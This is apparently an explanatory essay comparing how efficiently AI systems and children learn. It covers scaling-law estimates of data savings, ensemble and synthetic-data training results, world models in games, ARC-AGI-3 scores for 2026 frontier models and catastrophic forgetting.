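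Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, got much more out of the same kind of video by changing what the network had to predict. The network received one full frame and a random tenth of another from less than half a second later, and had to fill in the rest of the second frame. Doing this well required using the first frame to infer what things looked like and the few visible patches of the second to infer how they had moved. The researchers could then find an object without labelled examples by simulating the movement of one of its patches and checking what else the network predicted would move with it.

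After training on 868 hours of children's video, the network tracked motion and picked out objects almost as well as specialist systems trained with human labels. Given two views of a scene, it correctly identified the farther of two points more than 90% of the time. It did about as well with only 132 hours from one child, even after a single pass through the video in order of the child's age. Its performance fell sharply when the researchers hid equal shares of both frames instead.

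The network is a standard type, so this result fits Knoche's view that familiar parts can achieve a lot if researchers combine them well. But the result covers only part of what a toddler knows. The network doesn't learn what things are called, and because it gets only two frames, it can't keep track of an object that has gone out of sight. The researchers also wrote the short procedures that query it. They argue that evolution could have built equivalents into the brain, since such procedures would fit in a genome, but they have no direct evidence that it did.

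### Grammar and the growth of vocabulary

The BabyLM challenge limits how much text a model can train on but, as *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out, not how much computing it can use. Bazin and colleagues collected the best results on the usual grammar test, which uses pairs of sentences. The top score was 81% for a model trained on 10 million words and only five points higher, 86%, for one trained on 100 million. Individual people score about 90%, and a group's combined judgement reaches 96%.

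Models do much worse on some rarer constructions. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, a speaker has to move the second "is", not the first, to the front. Models trained on 10 million or 50 million words were barely better than chance at forming questions. Several studies suggest that children have nearly adult grammar by age five, after hearing about 50 million words.

The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children could not work out such rules from what they hear and must be born with limits on the grammars they consider. If he was right, part of the human head start in language is specific to language. Bazin and colleagues conclude that the results don't settle the matter. Networks without such limits fail when trained on about as much language as a child hears, but that doesn't mean every learner without them would fail.

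Ordering the training text from simple to complex has not helped consistently either. Choosing what a model trains on next based on its progress so far has helped more, which fits the idea that people gain from choosing what to observe.

Children also get better at learning words as they go along. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, used parents' reports on 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In his model, the probability $p$ that a child says a particular word depends on the child's ability $\theta$ and the word's difficulty $\delta$:

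$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \theta - \delta, \qquad \theta = \xi + \kappa \log(t/a_0) + \log H$$

Here $\xi$ is the child's basic efficiency, $t$ is age, $a_0$ is a reference age and $H$ is a constant for waking hours. If every hour of experience counted equally, $\kappa$ would be 1, but Frank's estimates range from 10.6 to 13.3. Between 20 and 22 months, a $\kappa$ of 1 would raise a child's odds of saying a given word by 10%, whereas a $\kappa$ of 10.6 would multiply them by 2.7.

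Frank then trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, about as many as a three-year-old has heard, and the models' $\kappa$ stayed close to 1. Children seem to get something from their early experience that these models don't get from the same kind and amount of language.

Children may learn words faster as they get older partly because they use the words and grammar they already know to work out new ones. But their memory and processing speed also improve over these years, partly because the brain matures on a schedule that evolution set. Frank's data can't separate these two causes. The data also record what children say, so some of the acceleration may come from getting better at talking.

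### Twenty hours at the wheel

A teenager needs 20 to 30 hours of practice to learn to drive, but already has 16 years of other experience, or about 93,000 waking hours at 16 hours a day. Waymo's self-driving cars have covered 200 million driverless miles, which would take about 6.7 million hours at an average of 30 miles an hour. That is more than 300,000 times the teenager's 20 hours of practice, but only about 70 times the teenager's waking life.

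Patel says that self-driving systems have needed at least a thousand to ten thousand times more data than a teenager, even counting the teenager's 16 years of life. That estimate fits the 10 billion miles Tesla's customers have driven with its software, or about 3,600 teenage lifetimes, but not Waymo's driverless miles. Mileage is a poor basis for this comparison, though, because companies don't necessarily train on every mile, Waymo also uses billions of simulated miles, and both companies need a much safer driver than a beginner.

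Earlier experience could therefore account for most of the headline ratio, if a machine could use it. Byrnes objected that no known method could use such experience well enough to learn to drive in 30 hours. Knoche answered that the resulting system might be too big for a car's computer.

That would explain why no company sells such a system, but not why nobody has demonstrated one in a simulator, where the computer can be as large as a data centre. A better explanation is the cost of producing 16 years of rich simulated experience and training on it. The network that Aw and colleagues trained on one child's video has a small part of what such a system would need. It can predict how a scene will change when something moves, but its training did not involve choosing actions.

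## Whether more computing can take the place of data

Most of Knoche's remedies for machines' slow learning save data by using more computing. Researchers have now measured how much data several of them save, and a formula gives an upper limit on the savings from one of them, a larger network.

### What an infinitely large network would save

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel considers whether the brain's greater size could explain the human advantage. Patel answers that even infinitely many parameters would cut the data needed only about tenfold. Patel does not show the calculation, but it is short.

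It starts from a scaling law, a formula that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known one in 2022, and researchers call it the Chinchilla law after a model from the same project:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $L$ is the model's average error per token on text it has not seen, $N$ is its number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens it trains on. $E$ is the error that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the error from having too small a network, and the third is the error from having too little text. The other letters are constants that the researchers fit to their results, with $\alpha$ at 0.34 and $\beta$ at 0.28. Multiplying $N$ or $D$ by ten therefore roughly halves the matching term.

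The computing needed for training is roughly proportional to $N \times D$. On a fixed budget, then, a developer who wants 1% more parameters has to give up about 1% of the text. The first change lowers the size term by $\alpha$ per cent and the second raises the data term by $\beta$ per cent. At the split that minimises error, the two effects cancel:

$$\alpha \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

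The size term is therefore 0.28/0.34, or 0.82, times the data term. Now let $N$ grow without limit. The size term disappears, so the data term can rise to 1.82 times its old value before the total error is back where it started. That allows $D$ to fall by a factor of

$$\left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta} = 1.82^{1/0.28} \approx 8.5.$$

In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues found problems with the original fit and corrected the exponents to about 0.35 and 0.37, which makes the factor about 7. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) fitted the law to a different collection of text, and their exponents bring the factor back to 8.5. Patel says that other constants wouldn't change the nature of the result, and that seems right. If $\alpha$ is 0.34, the factor can't exceed 19 for any value of $\beta$.

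A network with as many parameters as the brain has synapses, 100 trillion, would need more data than an infinitely large one. Going from 5 trillion parameters, Patel's estimate for frontier models, to that size would cut the data needed by a factor of four to five.

The calculation assumes that the model starts at the best split between size and data, but many models don't. A small model costs less to run, so companies often train one on far more text than the best amount for its size. Kim, Kotha and colleagues, in *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, put current practice at up to 2,000 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 under the Chinchilla law. In such a model the size term is large relative to the data term, so extra parameters could save much more data. For a network trained on ten times the best amount of text for its size, infinite parameters would cut the data needed by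 a factor of about 29. At a hundred times the best amount, the factor is 140 to 180. Much of that saving comes from reversing the developer's decision to use extra text. The extra saving also matters less for the largest models if Patel's figures are right, because 100 trillion tokens for 5 trillion parameters is 20 tokens per parameter.

None of these factors comes close to 50,000, the low end of Patel's range for the human advantage. Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve.

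The calculation shows that making current models bigger won't be enough. But the law describes one training recipe, in which the model reads each piece of text once, and a different recipe could have a different limit. In theory, a system could learn from far less data. Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that dates from 1964, considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and averages their predictions, giving more weight to shorter programs. However long it runs, its total avoidable error is at most about the length, in bits, of the shortest program that generates the data. It therefore needs very little data unless the pattern it is learning is very complicated. But it also needs infinite computing, so the practical question is how much of this reduction in data is possible with an affordable computer.

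### Reading the same text hundreds of times

In September 2025 Kim and colleagues asked how best to train a model with limited text but unlimited computing. They expect developers to face this problem soon, because the computing used for pretraining grows about fourfold a year, while the supply of web text grows about 3%. They used 200 million tokens, which is also Patel's figure for all the language a person encounters by age 18.

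Repeating the text soon stops working. A network trained on it too many times, or with too many parameters, starts to memorise it, and its error on new text rises. The first remedy was much stronger weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, so that only values the data keeps supporting stay large. The best strength for the largest networks was more than 30 times the usual one. With this stronger decay, error kept falling as the networks grew.

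The second remedy was an ensemble, meaning several networks that start from different random numbers and train separately on the same text. Averaging their predictions helps because each network learns partly different patterns. Three networks of 300 million parameters each did better than the predicted limit for a single network of any size.

Kim and colleagues' headline estimate is that the two remedies together need 5.17 times less data than the standard recipe, a figure extrapolated to infinitely many, infinitely large networks. The best ensemble they trained, five networks of 1.4 billion parameters each, needed 3.75 times less. Both figures are below the 8.5 from the scaling law, partly because their standard recipe already repeated the text and used a larger network than the Chinchilla law recommends.

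Running many networks for every prediction takes a lot of computation, but distilling them into one network keeps most of the gain. A single 300-million-parameter network that learned from an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the improvement. A network trained on a mixture of the real text and text generated by an earlier network of the same size also did better than the earlier one, although it received no new information from outside.

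Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) is a public contest on the same problem. Entrants get 100 million tokens of web text and nearly unlimited computing, and the model with the lowest error on unseen text wins. The first entry, in February 2026, was a single network that took 47 minutes and about $12 to train. On 19 March, Q Labs announced that an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total had matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens, ten times as much data.

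Besides averaging, the entrants trained each new network partly on the previous one's predictions and sent each token through some of the layers several times. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, which tested reusing layers on BabyLM-sized collections of text, explains that this should help because it adds computing without adding parameters. The usual ways of using more computing on a fixed text also add parameters, which make the results worse past a certain point.

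By 23 April the contest's lowest error had fallen from 3.40 to 3.00. The winning run took 68 hours on 32 data-centre chips, which would cost about $4,000 at the rate paid for the first entry. According to Q Labs, a small model can read the whole text once in 30 seconds on eight such chips, so the winning run used more than 30,000 times as much computing.

In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) found a way to produce many networks with less computing. They train one network in cycles. At the start of each cycle they make large changes to its parameters, which move it away from its previous solution, and then make smaller and smaller changes until it settles into another. They save a copy at the end of every cycle. Each copy learns from the text and from the copy before it, and a final step calculates how much weight to give each one. The chosen copies are often not the best individually,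 but they make different mistakes.

After only 56 readings of the text, this method matched a strong ensemble that had read it 256 times. In the largest run, five networks read the text 960 times in total and produced 480 copies. By the contest's measure, they needed 12.9 times less data to reach the same error, and 16 times less to reach the same average score on three standard tests. But going from 256 readings to 960 raised the first figure only from 12 to 12.9, so this approach may be close to its limit for a text of this length.

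The system's knowledge was also still fairly limited. After training on about as much language as a child encounters by age ten or twelve, it answered 49% of the questions correctly on a test of easy grade-school science. Most children would presumably do better, though they have also had science lessons.

Whether such savings would carry over to frontier models is unclear. Kim and colleagues tried up to 1.6 billion tokens and found that the error fell at nearly the same rate under every recipe as the text grew, which would keep the saving constant. Qin and colleagues' results on repeated text point the other way. They replaced $D$ in the scaling law with

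$$D + \eta D'$$

where $D'$ is the number of repeated or reworded tokens and $\eta$ is the value of one such token relative to a fresh one. In models of up to 600 million parameters, $\eta$ fell as the network grew, as fresh text became more plentiful and as the repetition went on, so that the total benefit levelled off. With 20 fresh tokens per parameter, their formula implies that endless repetition is worth at most five times the original text for a model of 600 million parameters, and 1.6 times for one of 70 billion.

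The second number is a big extrapolation, since 70 billion is more than a hundred times the size of anything they trained. They also didn't test ensembles, so both groups could be right. Cost is a more immediate obstacle. A company can spend $4,000 to get more out of 100 million tokens, which might be a good way to teach a model from one organisation's own documents. But a frontier training run already uses about as much computing as its developer can afford. If computing keeps growing fourfold a year, a further 30,000-fold increase would take more than seven years.

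### Text that no person wrote

A developer can also use computing to generate new text rather than repeat existing text. In 2025, Zitong Yang and colleagues proposed a way to do this called synthetic bootstrapped pretraining. Ordinary training treats each document separately, even when two documents, such as a news story and an encyclopedia entry, describe the same earthquake. Their method finds pairs of similar documents in the training text and trains a model to write one from the other. This requires the model to infer what the first document is about. The model then writes new documents related to those in the collection, and a new model trains on the original and generated texts together.

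They tested this with up to a trillion tokens, 10,000 times as many as in the Slowrun contest. The method beat plain repetition and achieved up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that 20 times as much real text would have brought. If accuracy rises by the same amount with each doubling of the text, about six times as much real text would bring 60% of that improvement. This is the best evidence that savings of this kind aren't confined to small experiments.

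Lee and colleagues (2026) tried training on meaningless data from cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all change step by step according to the same rule, based on the previous states of their neighbours. Every grid followed a different, randomly chosen rule, so a network could predict the next state only by working out the rule from what it had seen so far. They expected this skill to help with language too. After training on 164 million tokens of grids, a model with 1.6 billion parameters learned ordinary text 5.7% better, as measured by perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error. Knoche cited this as an example of a method that saves both data and computing.

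The result has not held up well. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment and at first found a similar gain of 5.4%. They then changed the random numbers from which the networks start training. Both networks improved, but the one that had never seen a grid improved more, which closed the gap between them.

Stern and colleagues also compared several kinds of artificial data with ordinary text at equal computing, and the artificial data never gave lower error. Even with only 100 million tokens of real text, training on the same text again worked better than using artificial data. When they added the grids to the normal training and didn't count the extra computing, the grids helped at 50 million and 100 million tokens of text but not at a billion. The networks lost what they had learned from the grids once they started training on language.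 Mixing the two kinds of data throughout training prevented this, but didn't make the networks significantly better at language.

Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, let the system choose its own artificial data. One network, the generator, writes short computer programs whose outputs become training data for a second network, the learner. Both networks start with random parameters. The researchers reward the generator when a sequence would push the learner's parameters further in the direction they have already been moving. A sequence that the learner has mastered hardly pushes them at all, and noise pushes them in no consistent direction, so neither earns much reward. Rewarding difficulty wouldn't work, because the most difficult sequence is pure noise.

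Within 512 rounds, the generator found programs that produce the Fibonacci numbers and several other well-known sequences. Random sampling would be expected to take more than 53,000 rounds to find any of them. The learner never trained on natural data, though the researchers did use real text and DNA to choose some of the training settings. As computing increased, it became steadily better at predicting English text, images, music and speech. The learner could also pick up simple tasks from examples, such as reversing a string or adding two numbers.

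Buș (2026), in *Inteligența artificială își schimbă regulile de învățare*, reported Tel Aviv University's announcement of the work in November, and wrote that the method might later help systems learn more efficiently from real data. So far that benefit is small. After self-play, a network trained on recorded sounds levelled off after 320 million tokens, compared with 496 million for a network starting from scratch. For images the figures were 421 million and 588 million. Both networks read the same collection more than once, so this is mainly a saving in training time. The gap between their errors had also narrowed considerably by the end. All the models had fewer than 25 million parameters, and the comparison leaves out the computing used for self-play.

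More useful for the wider question is Cowsik and colleagues' suggestion for revising the scaling law. They keep the rest of the law and split its data term in two:

$$\frac{B}{D^{\beta}} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{C}{D_u^{\gamma}} + \frac{B}{D_c^{\beta}}$$

$D_u$ is the amount of universal structure a model has been exposed to, meaning patterns such as copying, counting and nesting that appear in every kind of data. $D_c$ is the amount of contingent information, meaning facts that happen to be true of this world. Computing can produce more universal structure but not more contingent information, so a model can't learn the capital of Mongolia from any amount of self-play.

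If this is right, part of the gap between people and language models is a difference in how many facts they know, and no learning method could get the extra facts from 200 million tokens that don't mention them. Better use of computing could, in principle, narrow the rest of the gap.

### The savings beside the gap

| Approach | Real text used | Times less data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Infinitely many parameters, by the Chinchilla law | Any amount, read once | 7 to 8.5 |
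| Kim and colleagues, best ensemble trained | 200 million tokens | 3.75 |
| Kim and colleagues, extrapolated limit | 200 million tokens | 5.17 |
| Q Labs, March 2026 | 100 million tokens | 10 |
| Mandal and colleagues | 100 million tokens | 12.9 on error, 16 on tests |
| Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining | Up to 1 trillion tokens | About 6 |
| Cellular automata at equal computing | 100 million tokens or more | No saving |

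If a frontier model is trained on 20 trillion tokens, the comparable ratio for a child of 12 is 150,000. Dividing that by 12.9 leaves about 12,000. The savings can't be multiplied together, because they overlap. For example, the best ensembles already use large networks, so their saving includes some of the benefit in the first row.

These results come from only about a year of work, much of it by small groups, and most of the techniques are old. Progress from 3.75 to 12.9 in nine months supports Knoche's view that nobody had tried very hard. It also supports Patel, because known methods have so far closed about one of the five factors of ten, using an enormous amount of computing.

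A much larger saving in data comes from letting the system choose what to learn from. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) studied the stage of training in which people compare two answers and say which they prefer. Developers normally collect all the comparisons before training the model. Their system instead learns as the choices arrive, estimates how unsure it is about people's preferences, and uses this to decide which answers to ask about. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it did as well as the usual method did with 200,000. Extrapolating, they expect it to need only a million choices to match the usual method with a billion.

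A thousandfold saving would make a large difference, but it is a forecast well beyond the range of the experiment, in which another AI model made the choices in place of people. The tenfold saving is better supported, and it fits the view that part of the human advantage comes from choosing what to observe. It also applies to a model that has already been pretrained, and Patel thinks the need for so many examples is hardest to excuse in such models.

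### Practising in imagination

Computing has replaced far more data in games. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, shows how much practice a system can need without such savings. It first imitated 971,000 recorded games between people, or about 18 years of play. It then played against versions of itself for roughly 13,300 years, by Knoche's estimate from the published details, and had to run the actual game for all of that practice. A person can become competitive in well under a year.

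A system with a world model can avoid most of this. It plays the real game for a while and records what it saw, what it did, what happened next and how many points it got. From these records, a network learns to predict what an action will lead to and how many points it will earn. It usually predicts a compact description of the scene, because predicting every pixel would be wasteful. The system can then start from a recorded situation, choose an action, let the network predict the result, and repeat. If a predicted sequence ends well, training makes those actions more likely. The system returns to the real game from time to time, which corrects the network's mistakes and exposes it to new situations.

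EfficientZero V2, which Wang and colleagues published in 2024, combines a world model with planning. Before each move, it tries out a few actions in the model and uses most of its computing on the promising ones. It also reanalyzes its old games with its latest network, so it can learn something new from them.

On a standard set of 26 Atari games, EfficientZero V2 gets 100,000 actions to learn each game, or about two hours of play. DQN, the 2015 program that did badly at Frostbite, had 500 times as much. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1, EfficientZero V2 has a mean score of 2.43 and a median of 1.29. These scores are the basis for the claim that it becomes better than people in two hours.

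EfficientZero V2 beat the human score on 15 games and fell short on the other 11. A few very large wins pull up the average, such as Asterix, where it scored about 62,000 to the tester's 8,500. At Private Eye, a detective game in which points are rare, it scored 100 to the tester's 70,000 or so. It tends to do well when a game calls for quick reactions and gives points constantly, and badly when a player has to explore or carry out a long plan, as in Frostbite, where it still falls short of the human score. People start such games already expecting keys to open doors, so they have some idea where to look, whereas a world model can't predict a reward it has never encountered.

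Danijar Hafner and colleagues' Dreamer systems use world models in games that take much longer. DreamerV3 (2023) was the first program to collect diamonds in the building game Minecraft from scratch, without human examples. Collecting a diamond takes thousands of actions in the right order, with very few rewards along the way. DreamerV3 learned to act from play simulated by its world model, and the same settings worked on more than 150 other tasks.

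Dreamer 4 (2025) learned to find diamonds in Minecraft without practising in the game itself. Its world model learned from 2,500 hours of recordings of people playing, and the program then practised only inside that model. It did much better than earlier programs that had imitated 100 times as much recorded play. The model needed the players' key presses for only 100 of the 2,500 hours to learn most of what it could about the effects of actions. This matters for robotics, because video of people doing things is much easier to find than recordings of their exact movements. Even so, 2,500 hours is more than a year of full-time play, and a new player needs far less to find a diamond.

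Extra computing saves more data in games than in text because a game is a small world with fixed rules. Once a network predicts those rules correctly, it can generate any amount of accurate practice. Text describes a world that no model of today's size can predict in the same way, so a language model that writes its own training text can't discover which of its invented facts are true. Driving is somewhere in between, since Waymo and Tesla still need a great deal of real driving despite having learned simulators. Researchers have also worked on Atari games for more than a decade, unlike the newly invented games in the ARC-AGI-3 test.

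Byrnes, who thinks rehearsal should count as experience, would count all the imagined play. Whether he is right depends on what the count is for. For a robotics company that has to pay for each hour of recording, imagined practice is computing rather than data, because it adds no information beyond what the network learned from real play. But a program that gets two hours of real play and 1,000 hours of imagined play has matched a person's two hours without learning as a person does, because nobody could imagine 1,000 hours of play in an afternoon. A fair comparison would give both the real and the imagined hours.

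Imagined practice is also only as good as the world model. A program whose recordings contain no icy roads can practice indefinitely on imagined roads without learning to handle a skid. A person who has never driven on ice may have slipped on it while walking, and so can guess that braking hard is a bad idea. To make the same guess, the program would need a model that applies what it learned in one setting to another, which Knoche lists among the few ideas still missing.

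## How well trained models learn unfamiliar tasks and keep what they learn

A model that needed trillions of tokens of training may still learn quickly afterwards, just as an adult with decades of experience can pick up a card game in ten minutes. Frontier models learn many things within a session, and in 2026 they overtook people on the best-known test of how fast a newcomer can work out an unfamiliar game. But they are much worse at keeping what they learn.

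### How a model learns within a session

In-context learning changes none of a model's parameters. It works because everything the network calculates depends on the session so far. For each token it processes, the network produces a list of numbers called a query and compares it with another list, a key, for every earlier token. The better the match, the more that earlier token contributes to the result. Leaving out a scaling factor, the calculation is

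$$o = \sum_j w_j v_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{q \cdot k_j}}{\sum_i e^{q \cdot k_i}}$$

where $q$ is the query, $k_j$ is the key for earlier token $j$, $v_j$ is the information that token can pass on, and $w_j$ is its share of the result $o$. Training fixes how the network produces these lists, and the session supplies the tokens.

In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic found that networks use this mechanism to look up earlier cases. If a user has written that a "blick" is a spoon and "blick" comes up again, the network finds the earlier use and raises the probability of whatever followed it.

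The same year, Shivam Garg and colleagues at Stanford showed how good such a learner can become. They trained a network only on made-up arithmetic. Each session used a new rule with 20 hidden numbers, and the network had to infer the rule from examples. After about 20 examples it did roughly as well as the standard statistical method, and in general nobody can work out 20 unknowns from fewer. The training was very inefficient, using tens of millions of practice rules, but the trained network could learn a new rule from almost as few examples as possible. It could do this only for the family of rules it had practised, and the researchers trained other networks for other families.

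Some limits come from the instructions and would apply to any learner. Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026) prove in *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers* that when the possible tasks are too varied to be distinguished by the prompt, some error remains however good the model is. In their example, a patient's pain can be anywhere between 0 and 1, but the patient reports it on a ten-point scale. The best guess is the middle of the reported band, which leaves an average squared error of 0.1²/12, or about 0.0008. A doctor who heard only that number would do no better. Mguni and colleagues suggest also giving the model images or an external memory. A learner could also get the missing information by asking questions or trying things out, which the newest tests of fast learning allow.

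### Puzzles that reward quick learning

In 2019 François Chollet, then at Google, argued that a test of intelligence should measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, because a system can become skilled at almost any fixed task with enough training. In each of his puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old answers doesn't help.

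The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reviews the history of the ARC-AGI series. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. Making language models bigger brought little improvement. Test-time training had raised the best contest score to 53.5% by 2024. A typical program that uses this method rotates and recolours the puzzle's few examples to make more, briefly trains a copy of its network on them, answers the puzzle, and discards the copy. Models that reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o3, were the next to do well.

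ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that combine several rules and take people about five minutes each. The winning contest entry that year solved 24% of them. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in 2026, and Yi-Chia Chen's winning system reached 91.25%. The team's announcement, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, adds that the system used open-source AI and had no internet access.

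The foundation doubts that scores on these two tests still measure quick learning. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, for millions of puzzles. The foundation thinks something like this has happened, whether or not anyone intended it. As evidence, it cites Google's Gemini 3, which described 3 as green and 6 as magenta when given grids of bare numbers. ARC uses those colours for those numbers, but the prompt didn't mention them.

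### A game with no instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with small video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nobody explains the controls or the aim. The first level is easy, and later ones combine what the player has learned. The games contain no letters, numbers or pictures of familiar things like keys, which removes some of the clues that helped people in Dubey and colleagues' experiment. To keep the games distinct, the designers checked whether one program could solve two of them while being less than half as long as two separate programs. Of the 135 games, 110 are private, and their mechanics overlap little with those of the public ones.

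People can solve every game, though a given person may not be able to solve them all. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it if at least two of them finished every level. Many games had six or more successful players.

The score does compare a system's actions with a human baseline. If the baseline for level $l$ is $h_l$ actions and the system takes $a_l$, its score for the level is

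$$S_l = \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2,$$

up to a cap slightly above 1. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last is worth five fifteenths. As *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, only moves in the game count, so a system can do any amount of calculation between them without losing credit.

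The human baseline has also become easier to match. At launch it was the second-best performance among ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The foundation's April version uses roughly the median performance of the players who finished the level.

The foundation stops a run once a model has used five times the human number of actions on a level. A model that passed only the first of five levels, and used every allowed action to do so, would score 1/25 of 1/15, or 0.27%. The best model at launch scored 0.5% in the April version, so these models were barely getting through the introductory levels.

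The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes what went wrong in 160 runs that spring. Models often identified what each action did but failed to combine the observations. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth move that one action turned a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never worked out that it should aim the container before pouring. Models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated a key-matching game as similar to the arcade game Breakout and wasted its moves on that theory.

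Scores then rose very quickly. The adapted figures below come mostly from ARC Prize's *Results*. The standard score for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, and the standard scores for Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra come from Faisal.

| Model | Released or tested in 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% |
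| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The two setups differ in what the model can remember during a game. In the standard setup, the model loses its private reasoning after every move and keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup keeps the reasoning and summarises older material when the session gets too long. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes Chollet as accepting such settings if the developer didn't design them for the test and any customer can use them. The adapted setup seems fairer for comparing models with people, since the human players could remember their reasoning from earlier moves.

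*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports that in the adapted setup the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people even after they learned to finish the games.

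GPT-6 Astra is therefore more sample-efficient than people at these games. It makes up for having less practice by using more computation. Running it on the 55 games used for this test cost about $19,000, or $340 per game. Human players received about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

### Faster learning or practice on similar games

Every model that scored well on ARC-AGI-3 came out after the test's format was public, so its developers could have trained it on imitations. The best evidence that this matters comes from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles that Guanghan Ning wrote. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5's gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was far smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a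 puzzle that combined rules in an unusual way.

One would expect that from a model that had practised a genre of puzzle. Greg Kamradt, one of the test's creators, replied that one bad result might be a fluke, and that Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on a few ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, though by much less. Witness results can't establish what data Anthropic used.

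The contest results also show that systems built specifically for ARC-AGI-3 can score high on its hidden games. Faisal reports that the best entry in the 2026 contest scored 72.56%. Skill at the older puzzles doesn't guarantee a high score on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize lists Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, at 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

But practice on similar games can itself make a model learn faster, as it does for people, who also come to the test with years of games behind them. The important question is how unfamiliar a task can be before this advantage disappears. Opus 5's Witness results suggest that its advantage was narrower than its ARC-AGI-3 score implied. GPT-6 Astra scored far higher on games whose rules it had not seen, and some general ability to form and test theories seems the most likely explanation for at least part of that.

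In spring 2026 ARC Prize still argued that how well AI reasons depends on what its training has covered, and that even the latest models had limited ability to handle new fields. The September results are evidence against that view, at least for small games. The foundation doesn't regard them as proof of AGI, because each game has fixed rules, no element of chance and a definite end. These conditions don't hold in a new employee's first month. The foundation's next test, ARC-AGI-4, will measure the ability to invent new ideas.

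### Why new learning overwrites old

A person who has finished one of these games still remembers how to play it a week later, whereas a model has only the notes it saved. Developers could train the model on its session, but that risks catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages what the model learned before.

Even a network with two parameters can forget one task when it learns another. Suppose its answer is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and it has learned task A, which is to answer 2 when both inputs are 1, with $w_1 = w_2 = 1$. Task B is to answer 3 when the inputs are 1 and 0. Training on task B raises $w_1$ to 3 but leaves $w_2$ unchanged, because its input is zero. The network now gets task B right, but it answers 4 on task A. Setting $w_1 = 3$ and $w_2 = -1$ would get both right, but the examples for task B give no information about what $w_2$ should be.

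Researchers first saw this forgetting in tiny networks more than 35 years ago. *Transformer* reports that it is just as much of a problem in today's language models, and that some evidence suggests larger ones forget more. People also forget, but usually gradually.

Brains seem to avoid the problem by dividing learning between two regions. The hippocampus stores new memories quickly in groups of neurons that overlap very little, so one memory doesn't overwrite another. The neocortex changes slowly, more like an artificial network during training. In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly explained why a learner might need both systems. The hippocampus can hold a new experience and replay it to the neocortex over a long period, mixed with older ones, until the connections in the neocortex suit them all.

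Henry Molaison lost most of his hippocampus on both sides in a 1953 operation. He kept many of his older memories but could form almost no new memories of events. He could still follow a conversation, much as a language model can within a session.

### Ways of protecting what a model knows

Replay, in which developers mix old training examples with the new ones, is the remedy closest to what the brain does. In the two-parameter network, adding the example from task A to the training for task B is enough for the network to reach the solution that satisfies both tasks.

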